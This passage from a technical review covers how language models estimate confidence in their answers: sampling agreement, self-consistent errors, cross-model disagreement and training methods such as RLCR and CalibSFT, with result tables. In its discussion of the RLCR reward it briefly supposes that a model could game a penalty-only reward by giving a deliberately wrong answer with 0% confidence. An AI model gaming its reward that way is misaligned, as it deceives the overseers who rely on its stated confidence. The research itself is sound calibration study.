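| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA, P(True) | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA, text | 0.170 | 0.208 | 0.079 | 0.748 | 0.595 | 0.697 |

DINCO had a lower ECE than vote share in every row, and with P(True) it also ranked answers better. But combining the signals did not always improve calibration. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding vote share to normalised confidence more than doubled the ECE.

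The text-only rows are the main exception to the pattern in Del's results. In those rows, the combination ranked answers worse than vote share alone, by a wide margin for GPT-4.1. Stated confidence was a weak signal on these obscure questions, and normalising it may have given it more influence. Raw stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale, so in an equal-weight sum they mostly break ties. Normalised confidences are more spread out and can outweigh vote share. If normalising did increase the influence of stated confidence here, the choice of weights matters more for DINCO than it did for Del's sum.

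For Qwen3-8B, more samples would not have made vote share as good as DINCO. A vote share from 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computing as DINCO and was hardly better than one from ten. Ties are part of the reason. About 27% of all pairs of questions had the same vote share with ten samples, and about 17% still did with 100, while DINCO gave almost no pairs the same score.

### How many chains to buy

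Getting a stated confidence takes very little computing once the model has produced a chain of reasoning. A request at the end of the prompt adds a few tokens to the reply, and Taubenfeld and colleagues' separate rating step added about 20 tokens of input and one of output. Most of the computing goes into additional chains, each of which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. DINCO needed 32% more computing than ten-sample voting when the answers were short. With a reasoning model, it could need far more if the model produced a long chain for each question about an alternative.

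Del's averages give a rough return on each additional chain. The first row compares the two-sample hybrid with a single stated confidence.

| Step | Extra chains | AUROC gain per chain, mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.129 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| From 2 to 5 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| From 5 to 8 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Even if the mathematics figure in the first row is actually closer to 0.08, the second chain adds many times as much as any later one. If chains average 20,000 tokens, going from two to eight uses another 120,000 tokens per question and adds about 0.02 in science and the humanities.

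Adding a second chain does not improve accuracy, because a random draw settles every disagreement between the two. In science, accuracy was 79.1% with one or two chains, 80.8% with five and 81.0% with eight. Accuracy in the other areas also rose by 1.5 to 2 points with five chains and very little after that. Two chains are therefore reasonable if the aim is only to flag doubtful answers, and about five if the aim is also to improve them.

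Shorter chains are another way to save compute. When Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b at equal token budgets, vote share ranked answers markedly better with short chains, while stated confidence still ranked them well with long ones. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) needs only one chain. It measures the amount of hedging relative to verification in the chain, puts this measure and stated confidence on a common scale, and adds them. The resulting score ranks answers but is not a probability. Training a model to predict its own reliability would also remove the need for repeated sampling, but that requires access to the model or a separate predictor.

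An operator could also vary the number of chains by question, which Chen and Mueller leave for future work. One simple rule is to draw two chains and add a third only if they disagree, since otherwise the third can't change the answer. If the first two disagree on 15% of questions, this rule uses an average of 2.15 chains per question.

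## Errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal

A rule that stops sampling when two reasoning chains agree also stops when both contain the same mistake. Vote counts, prompt ensembles and self-assessment share this weakness because each uses a single model. They can measure only the uncertainty that appears in that model's output, and the output may show none even when the answer is false.

### What more samples can and cannot correct

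Take all the questions on which a model gives its favoured answer with frequency p over an unlimited number of samples. Let a be the fraction of those answers that are right. The error of a vote share is then

vote share − a = (vote share − p) + (p − a)

The difference between the vote share and p is the sampling error described earlier. Sampling more chains reduces it but leaves the accuracy gap, p − a, unchanged. If p is 0.95 and a is 0.60, the typical sampling error is about 0.07 with 10 chains and 0.007 with 1,000, but the gap is 0.35 in both cases. The extra chains only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

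In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time because it has learned a widespread misconception. Suppose all 40 chains repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The same model may also answer "Paris" in all 40 chains when asked for the capital of France. The vote share is 1 in both cases, so no formula applied to the votes can separate the fact from the myth. Rewording the question may not help either. Asking the model to assess its answer draws on the same training, but the self-assessment could still contain information that the votes lack.

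### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions of SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

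Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. If a small model makes 20 varying and 5 repeated errors per 100 questions, and a large model makes 5 of each, the repeated share rises from a fifth to a half.

Tan and colleagues then tried several detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test mixed correct answers with only one kind of error. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

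| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy's collapse on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all its samples agree, so its entropy is about as low as possible, and a correct answer can hardly score lower. The decline of P(True) and the probes is more informative because the definition does not require it. Both still did better than guessing, so the models' internal states held some evidence of errors that their sampled answers did not reveal.

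Reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, drew eight samples per problem, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning made matches more likely in all ten comparisons. The probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and from 0.609 to 0.744 for Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. The pattern held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes erred. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

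High agreement between samples can be a very poor guide to correctness on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course drew from the GPT-4.1 family, at 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. Ding warns that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed. GPT-4.1 is also an older model without reasoning training, so the 48% figure doesn't carry over to current models.

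Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied where such wrong majorities come from. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model prefers each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in a different run. In five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, and preferences that shift from run to run could account for the rest. The samples thus behave much like independent draws from a distribution that favours the wrong answer, so drawing more of them confirms that preference.

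### Errors shared across prompts

Varying the prompt helps only as far as different prompts produce different errors. Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, made an early measurement of this with GPT-J-6B, a small open model, on three language-understanding tasks. They built sets of five prompts, either by changing the solved examples or by changing the template, and computed the overlap between the prompts' errors:

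overlap = questions both prompts get wrong / questions at least one gets wrong

The average overlap was 0.42 with different examples and 0.40 with different templates. If two prompts were each 60% accurate and their errors were independent, the overlap would be 0.16/0.64, or 0.25.

At that accuracy, an overlap of 0.42 means that both prompts fail on about 24% of questions instead of 16%, which is a correlation of about 0.32. If every pair of n prompts has correlation ρ, averaging them leaves this fraction of a single prompt's variance:

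ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging five prompts leaves about 46% of a single prompt's error variance, compared with 20% if the prompts' errors were independent, and no number of prompts could bring it below 32%. Prompt ensembles can therefore help, as Cox and colleagues found, but only up to this limit. Some of the overlap in errors probably arises because some questions are hard however they are worded.

Arora and colleagues replaced majority voting with a method that estimates, without labelled answers, how accurate each prompt is and which prompts tend to err together. It beat the majority vote by up to 8.7 percentage points and was at least as good on 16 of 20 tasks. Such a method can give near-duplicate prompts less weight, but it cannot detect the error when every prompt leads to the same wrong answer.

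### Fewer distinct answers after post-training

Post-training can increase agreement without making the answers more accurate. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its length-normalised probability was at least 0.95. The last two columns show the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts.

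| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong share, base | Wrong share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

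Huang and colleagues emphasise that the tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Part of this increase arises because the tuned models gave many more confident answers overall, including right ones, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose at least threefold in every model. The chat format explains only some of the effect. When the tuned Mistral-7B received the same bare prompts as its base version, it still made 13.7 times as many confident errors.

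Resampling exposed few of these mistakes. For 68.4% of them, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in ten new samples at temperature 0.7. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in the base models to 0.51, near chance, in the tuned ones. Not all post-trained models give near-chance results, since semantic entropy ranked answers well on the distilled reasoning model that Podolak and Verma tested.

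A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages, drawing 16 samples per prompt. On GSM8K, a single sample from the final reasoning version was right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, and much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Choosing the most common answer by vote therefore added only 0.4%, against 24% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every version less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test. Switching off the reasoning chain did not restore the variety, so the loss comes from the trained weights. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that variety of meaning falls as post-trained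 models get larger, but not as their base versions do.

### Disagreement that comes from the question

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. A model asked "Who is the president of this country?" may name different presidents in different samples, each correct for some country. Its most common answer then gets a low vote share even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate ambiguity from ignorance. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The model under test then answers the question with each clarification attached, and the entropy of the pooled answers splits into two terms:

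total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications, and the model always answers A under one and B under the other. The total entropy is 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the clarifications, so the uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity. If the model instead answers A half the time and B half the time under each clarification, the total is still 0.69, but all of it arises within the clarifications, which suggests that the model lacks knowledge. A plain vote would split evenly in both cases.

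The formula resembles the variance decomposition that Cox and colleagues applied to paraphrases. Paraphrases should preserve a question's meaning, so disagreement among the model's answers to them suggests a flaw in the model. But a clarification deliberately narrows the meaning, and if the answers change from one clarification to another, this suggests that the original question was underspecified.

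Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, which labels each question as ambiguous or not. With clarifications from GPT-4, the disagreement term identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The dataset's own clarifications raised it to 0.898, so the main difficulty is generating clarifications that cover the possible readings. For example, one question asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. If the clarifications don't distinguish between countries, the method finds no ambiguity. Low total uncertainty doesn't guarantee that an answer is true either, since a model can repeat a myth under every clarification.

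### Ranking with a faulty scale

Agreement can still help decide which answers to check first, since this requires good ranking but not accurate percentages. In Ding's data, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, though only between 0.20 and 0.59. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

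Agreement among samples also compares well with signals that take less computation. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on Apple devices and found that agreement among five samples beat the best single-pass signal by 0.194 in AUROC on factual questions and by 0.108 on arithmetic problems. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) measured how well signals find failures without too many false alarms. On GPQA, agreement scored about 0.78 and uncertainty measured within one answer scored about 0.42. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, although the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

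Agreement between samples can rank answers decently and still fail to reveal some errors. In a small audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional samples supported the wrong answer. Agreement still had an AUROC of 0.765. If every right answer had also received unanimous support, the AUROC would have been 5/9 + ½ × 4/9, or 0.78, because the five other errors would have ranked below all the right answers and the four unanimous errors would have tied with them. But no cut-off on agreement could have withheld those four errors without also withholding the unanimous right answers.

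### Correcting the scale with labelled questions

An operator can use questions with known answers to measure the real accuracy, a, and adjust vote shares to match it. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement on GPQA-Diamond were right 52% of the time, so each would get a confidence of 0.52. The standard error of this figure is about 0.05 with 100 labelled answers in that range and about 0.10 with 25.

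Temperature scaling needs fewer labelled examples because it fits only one number, but it cannot correct the confidence given by unanimous votes. A temperature of 2 changes vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, but shares of 1 and 0 stay the same at any temperature. Self-consistent errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer, have shares of 1 and 0. Correcting their confidence therefore requires measured accuracies or an adjustment that lowers unanimous shares below 1.

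Answers labelled as right or wrong can help correct much of the error in the scale of confidence scores. Hua and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, and Tian and colleagues did it by assigning GPT-4's confidence phrases their measured accuracies. But this correction cannot separate a myth that every sample repeats from a fact that every sample repeats, because both receive the same score, 0.52.

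The labels also have to come from similar questions and the same setup. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step, its high-agreement answers on GPQA-Diamond were right 72% of the time, so relabelling them as 0.52 would have understated their accuracy by 20 percentage points. More elaborate corrections have the same problem. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals to labelled problems from MATH-500, but it brought no improvement on the other four benchmarks. Tan and colleagues' probes transferred better between trivia and science questions, but their average AUROC on self-consistent errors still fell from 0.807 on the dataset that supplied the labels to 0.749 on the other.

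### Adding a second model or an outside check

A second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats, unless both make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

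Ding found signs of the same overlap between current models from different providers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 shared GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. Their individual answering tendencies would predict about 5 matches.

Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The two figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, many of which the other model may not have made. For example, if a second model is wrong on 40% of the first one's errors and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it shares 24% of the errors and could expose the other 76% by giving a different answer. Overlap may also be lower because free-text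 answers can be wrong in more ways than a choice among four options.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the benefit at a fixed budget of ten responses. They drew either ten from one model or two from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared two scores:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own responses

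total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its responses and the other models' responses

If a model repeats one wrong answer, the disagreement among its own answers is 0. If other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the total disagreement is 0.7, which makes the error visible. Averaged over the five models, total disagreement ranked answers better than disagreement within a model alone on all ten tasks, with AUROC gains of up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

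The gains were small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the many acceptable ways of wording an answer, but misconceptions that all the models share would have the same effect. The method can also raise false alarms when another model is wrong or when a question has several good answers.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors without answering the question itself, given labelled data and access to model internals. Tan and colleagues gave the second model the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined its output with that of a probe on the first model. The average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.807 to 0.864 with labels from the same dataset, and from 0.749 to 0.828 with labels from the other dataset. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved the detection of a 7-billion-parameter model's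 errors.

An outside check, such as running a program against tests or looking up a claim in a reliable source, does not depend on what any model has learned. It can therefore catch an error that every available model shares, if the tests or the source cover it. There is less experimental evidence that such checks improve confidence estimates. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant article, but it also rose when the prompt included flawed solutions, so the operator has to judge the source separately.

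## Training a model to give the estimate in one pass

A vote share from ten reasoning chains takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer, and the operator has to run the chains again for every new question. Training can move most of that compute to an earlier stage. The operator samples many answers to a fixed set of practice questions, works out how reliable the model was on each, and trains the model, or a small separate predictor, to give that number directly. This is a form of distillation, in which a predictor that uses little compute learns to imitate one that uses much more. Ten samples on each of 2,000 practice questions is 20,000 answers. If each new question then needs nine fewer chains, the operator saves as many answers as the practice questions required after about 2,200 new questions.

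### Accuracy targets and agreement targets

Suppose a model answers a practice question 50 times. With an answer key, the training target can be the success rate, the fraction of the 50 answers that are right. Without a key, it can be the agreement, the fraction that match a chosen answer. P(IK) was an early method that used success rates as targets. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a coarser target, the success rate averaged over each sub-task.

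The two targets differ most on repeated errors. If a model says in every sample that people use only 10% of their brains, its success rate is 0 but its agreement is 1, so training on agreement teaches it high confidence in the myth. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as one case of making a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. An agreement target does only that, since it trains the model to estimate how often it would repeat its answer.

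*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) uses both answer frequencies and known answers. It groups sampled answers by meaning and uses questions with known answers to convert each group's frequency into a probability. It then fine-tunes the model to state that probability in words next to its answer. The conversion corrects frequencies that overstate or understate the chance of being right, but answers with the same frequency still get the same probability.

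### Two answers per practice question

Agreement targets can be built from as few as two sampled answers per question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) do this in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (first presented as *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*). Their method, BASC, records whether the answers to each practice question match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the chance of a match equals the probability s that the model would repeat an answer, so the match rate over many questions estimates their average s.

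1. Give each first answer a preliminary score. This can be its length-normalised token probability, or the output of a small regression that predicts a match from the model's internal state.
2. On separate practice questions, replace each score with the match rate of answers that have similar scores. Isotonic regression does this while never letting the result fall as the score rises.
3. For a new question, generate one answer, compute its score and look up the corresponding match rate.

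If the second answer matches the first in 150 of 200 cases with scores near 0.9, a new answer with a score of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.75.

The tests covered nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions. Three of the models could not keep to the answer format on the factual questions, which left 36 combinations of model and question set. Each combination used 400 practice questions. The table shows the averages.

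| Estimate | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC on token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score from 2 answers | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC, learned score from 5 answers | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same method with an answer key | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
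| Vote share | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

BASC matched the calibration of a 100-sample vote share with a single answer, but its ranking was far worse. It gives similar confidence to many questions that the vote share would separate, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others, as in the wide bin of the earlier worked example. Its slightly lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that it contains more information than the vote share it imitates.

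Training without an answer key increased calibration error mainly on factual questions, where BASC with two answers had an ECE of 0.119, compared with 0.064 for the version trained on correct answers. On mathematics, the figures were 0.046 and 0.038. This would be expected if the models repeat more of their errors on factual questions, because agreement between answers would then overstate accuracy.

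Zollo and colleagues also prove that BASC's calibration error, measured against agreement, shrinks towards zero as the number of practice questions grows. The proof works for any preliminary score, but the bound on the error falls roughly as the inverse sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many. The proof does not cover calibration against the truth, which also depends on the gap between agreement and accuracy.

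With only 800 practice answers in total, the method was better calibrated than regressions fitted to precise agreement rates from 8,000 answers. It also worked almost as well when a separate small model read the question and answer, so an operator can use it on models that return only text.

### A pre-registered test on Gemma 3 4B

A separate predictor leaves the model's own statements unchanged. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train the confidence number that Gemma 3 4B states. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the evaluation data.

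Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The target confidence for training rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Setting these targets requires an answer key, although the paper's title refers to self-consistency. Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The plan's main hypothesis was that training would raise the AUROC of stated confidence on 1,000 new questions.

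| Version | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers near maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Planned training | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Training on all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The planned version failed, and the decision rules called for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Gemma got all ten answers right on 963 of the 1,107 remaining questions, so 87% of the labels were "95%". The model could therefore fit the labels well by always writing 95%.

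Cacioli then dropped the filter, which was not part of the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the confidence labels among the training questions brought it back to 0.501, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice with the format. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with and without the filter, which suggests the wrong answers in the training set were not the main cause of the fall.

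The rescued model almost always gave an estimate of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers in the low group and 77.1% in the high group, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Its extreme estimates resemble the training data, in which Gemma got either none or all of its answers right on 84.6% of the questions.

Cacioli compares the trained statement's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for ten samples and concludes that training preserved about three quarters of the signal. The 0.999 appears to come from counting correct samples, which an operator could not do without knowing the answers, so it is not a fair ceiling. A better comparison is the planned probe of Gemma's internal state, which reached 0.805. The trained statement came close, but the result comes from one small model and a single training run and needs a new pre-registered test.

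### Rewarding honest confidence

Fine-tuning on labels needs a target for every example. Reinforcement learning can instead score whatever number the model writes. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues (2025) added a quadratic penalty, in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

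reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, then

expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. The absolute difference between c and z would not work as the penalty, because the model would then do best by stating 100% whenever p is above one half.

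The reward for a right answer is also necessary, because with the penalty alone a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Two later papers, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Cohere), trained their own RLCR models for comparison. The first used Qwen3-8B. The table shows both papers' results on mathematics.

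| Model | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| Cohere 7B | None | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Cohere 7B | Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Cohere 7B | RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 |
| Cohere 30B | None | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
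| Cohere 30B | Correctness only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Cohere 30B | RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |

RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy gained from ordinary training and cut the ECE by more than half in each model. After training with correctness rewards alone, the two Cohere models' confidence was almost useless for ranking.

### Breaking the habit of high numbers

The quadratic penalty favours honesty, but a model can learn only from the numbers it actually writes. When Wang and colleagues sampled three models before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. For a simple version of the training process, they show that the push towards a given number is

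push towards value i = πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward overall)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes that value. Suppose a model is right on 30% of certain questions but states 95% in 98 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other two. The push towards 30% is about 0.008. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

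After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell much less than its accuracy on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of science and maths problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and gives each the target

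target = ½ × success rate on the question + ½ × z

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, each right one gets a target confidence of 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, the success rate, but the model also learns to tell right responses from wrong ones. CalibSFT then picks the same number of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones, which avoids the conflict that led Cacioli to filter the questions.

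Without the balancing step, about 76% of the model's confidence values were at the extremes, compared with 14% with it. The rescued Gemma model showed a similar pattern. The unbalanced version ranked answers slightly better (AUROC 0.817 against 0.799). The argument for balancing is that it gives the later reinforcement learning more values to explore.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Accuracy rose by just under two points in both groups. Starting from CalibSFT also improved average calibration and ranking for four other confidence-training methods, although the ECE did not fall in 19 of the 80 pairings of method and benchmark.

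CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less reliable. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B was right about 95% of the time, it made the model badly underconfident and raised the ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. On the benchmarks outside mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

Wang and colleagues also tested a hybrid estimate. They took the most common answer from several samples, usually four, and averaged the confidence stated in the samples that agreed with it. With this estimate, CalibSFT lowered the ECE of RLCR from 0.176 to 0.097 on mathematics and from 0.305 to 0.182 on the other benchmarks. Sampling still improved accuracy, from 67.2% to 72.3% on mathematics, but did little to improve the trained model's confidence estimates. The AUROC rose only from 0.863 with one response to 0.876 with several, and the ECE was slightly worse. This may be because the model had learned to predict the accuracy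 of a single response rather than that of a majority answer.

Training a model to give the estimate in one pass moves the extra computation to the training stage. Sampling the practice responses took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 127 needed for RLCR, and the fine-tuning took about 9. The same responses can be used for several training methods. Sampling ten responses per question instead of 50 reduced the sampling time to about 32 GPU-hours.

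### Numbers or words

Training can also make a model express its uncertainty in words. The CalibSFT experiments used the same targets in four formats, then trained each model with RLCR.

| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
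| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

A three-word confidence scale ranks answers less well because more answers tie. Part of its ECE comes from the scoring, which counts "high" as 0.75. On a benchmark where 95% of the answers are right, a model that always outputs "high" would have an ECE of 0.20. The finer probability scale ranks answers hardly any better than the one with steps of 0.05, so the coarser scale is enough for ranking.

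### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

CalibSFT combines a question's success rate and a response's correctness into one target. *CALIBER* trains the model to estimate them separately, the first before reasoning and the second after answering. Training rewards the first estimate for matching the success rate across all sampled responses to the question, and the second for matching whether that answer is correct. Both rewards use the quadratic penalty, alongside the usual reward for correct answers.

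The model also tended to repeat habitual values when it stated its confidence before reasoning. All responses to a question share one success rate, so if the model always writes similar numbers, the reward hardly varies and the model learns little from it. When the researchers used all the rewards from the start, these estimates collapsed to a handful of values. The researchers therefore trained the pre-reasoning estimate alone for 400 of the 500 steps on the 7B model, and for 100 steps on the 30B model.

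On maths problems like those used in training, the 7B model's final estimate had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for the best single-estimate method. With the 30B model, the advantage over RLCR was very small (0.022 against 0.029). A method that states confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 with the 30B model, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its scores matched the average accuracy but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

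Swapping the two targets tests whether the pairing matters. On familiar maths problems, the swap made no clear difference for the 7B model, whose ECE was 0.024 with it. On unfamiliar questions, the intended pairing had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, such as 0.082 against 0.128 for the 7B model on TriviaQA. The second estimate differed only modestly from the first. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by 5 percentage points on average when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

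### Teaching a model to state what a probe finds

Success rates measure a model's reliability on a question most directly, but they may not be the easiest target to learn. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also used its probe, which predicts correctness from a model's internal state just before the answer, as a teacher. The method, Probe-SD, has these steps.

1. Sample 20 responses to each TriviaQA practice question and score them with the probe.
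2. Replace the confidence in each response with the probe's score, including any confidence figures within the reasoning chain.
3. Use another language model to reject responses whose wording clashes with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%.
4. Fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

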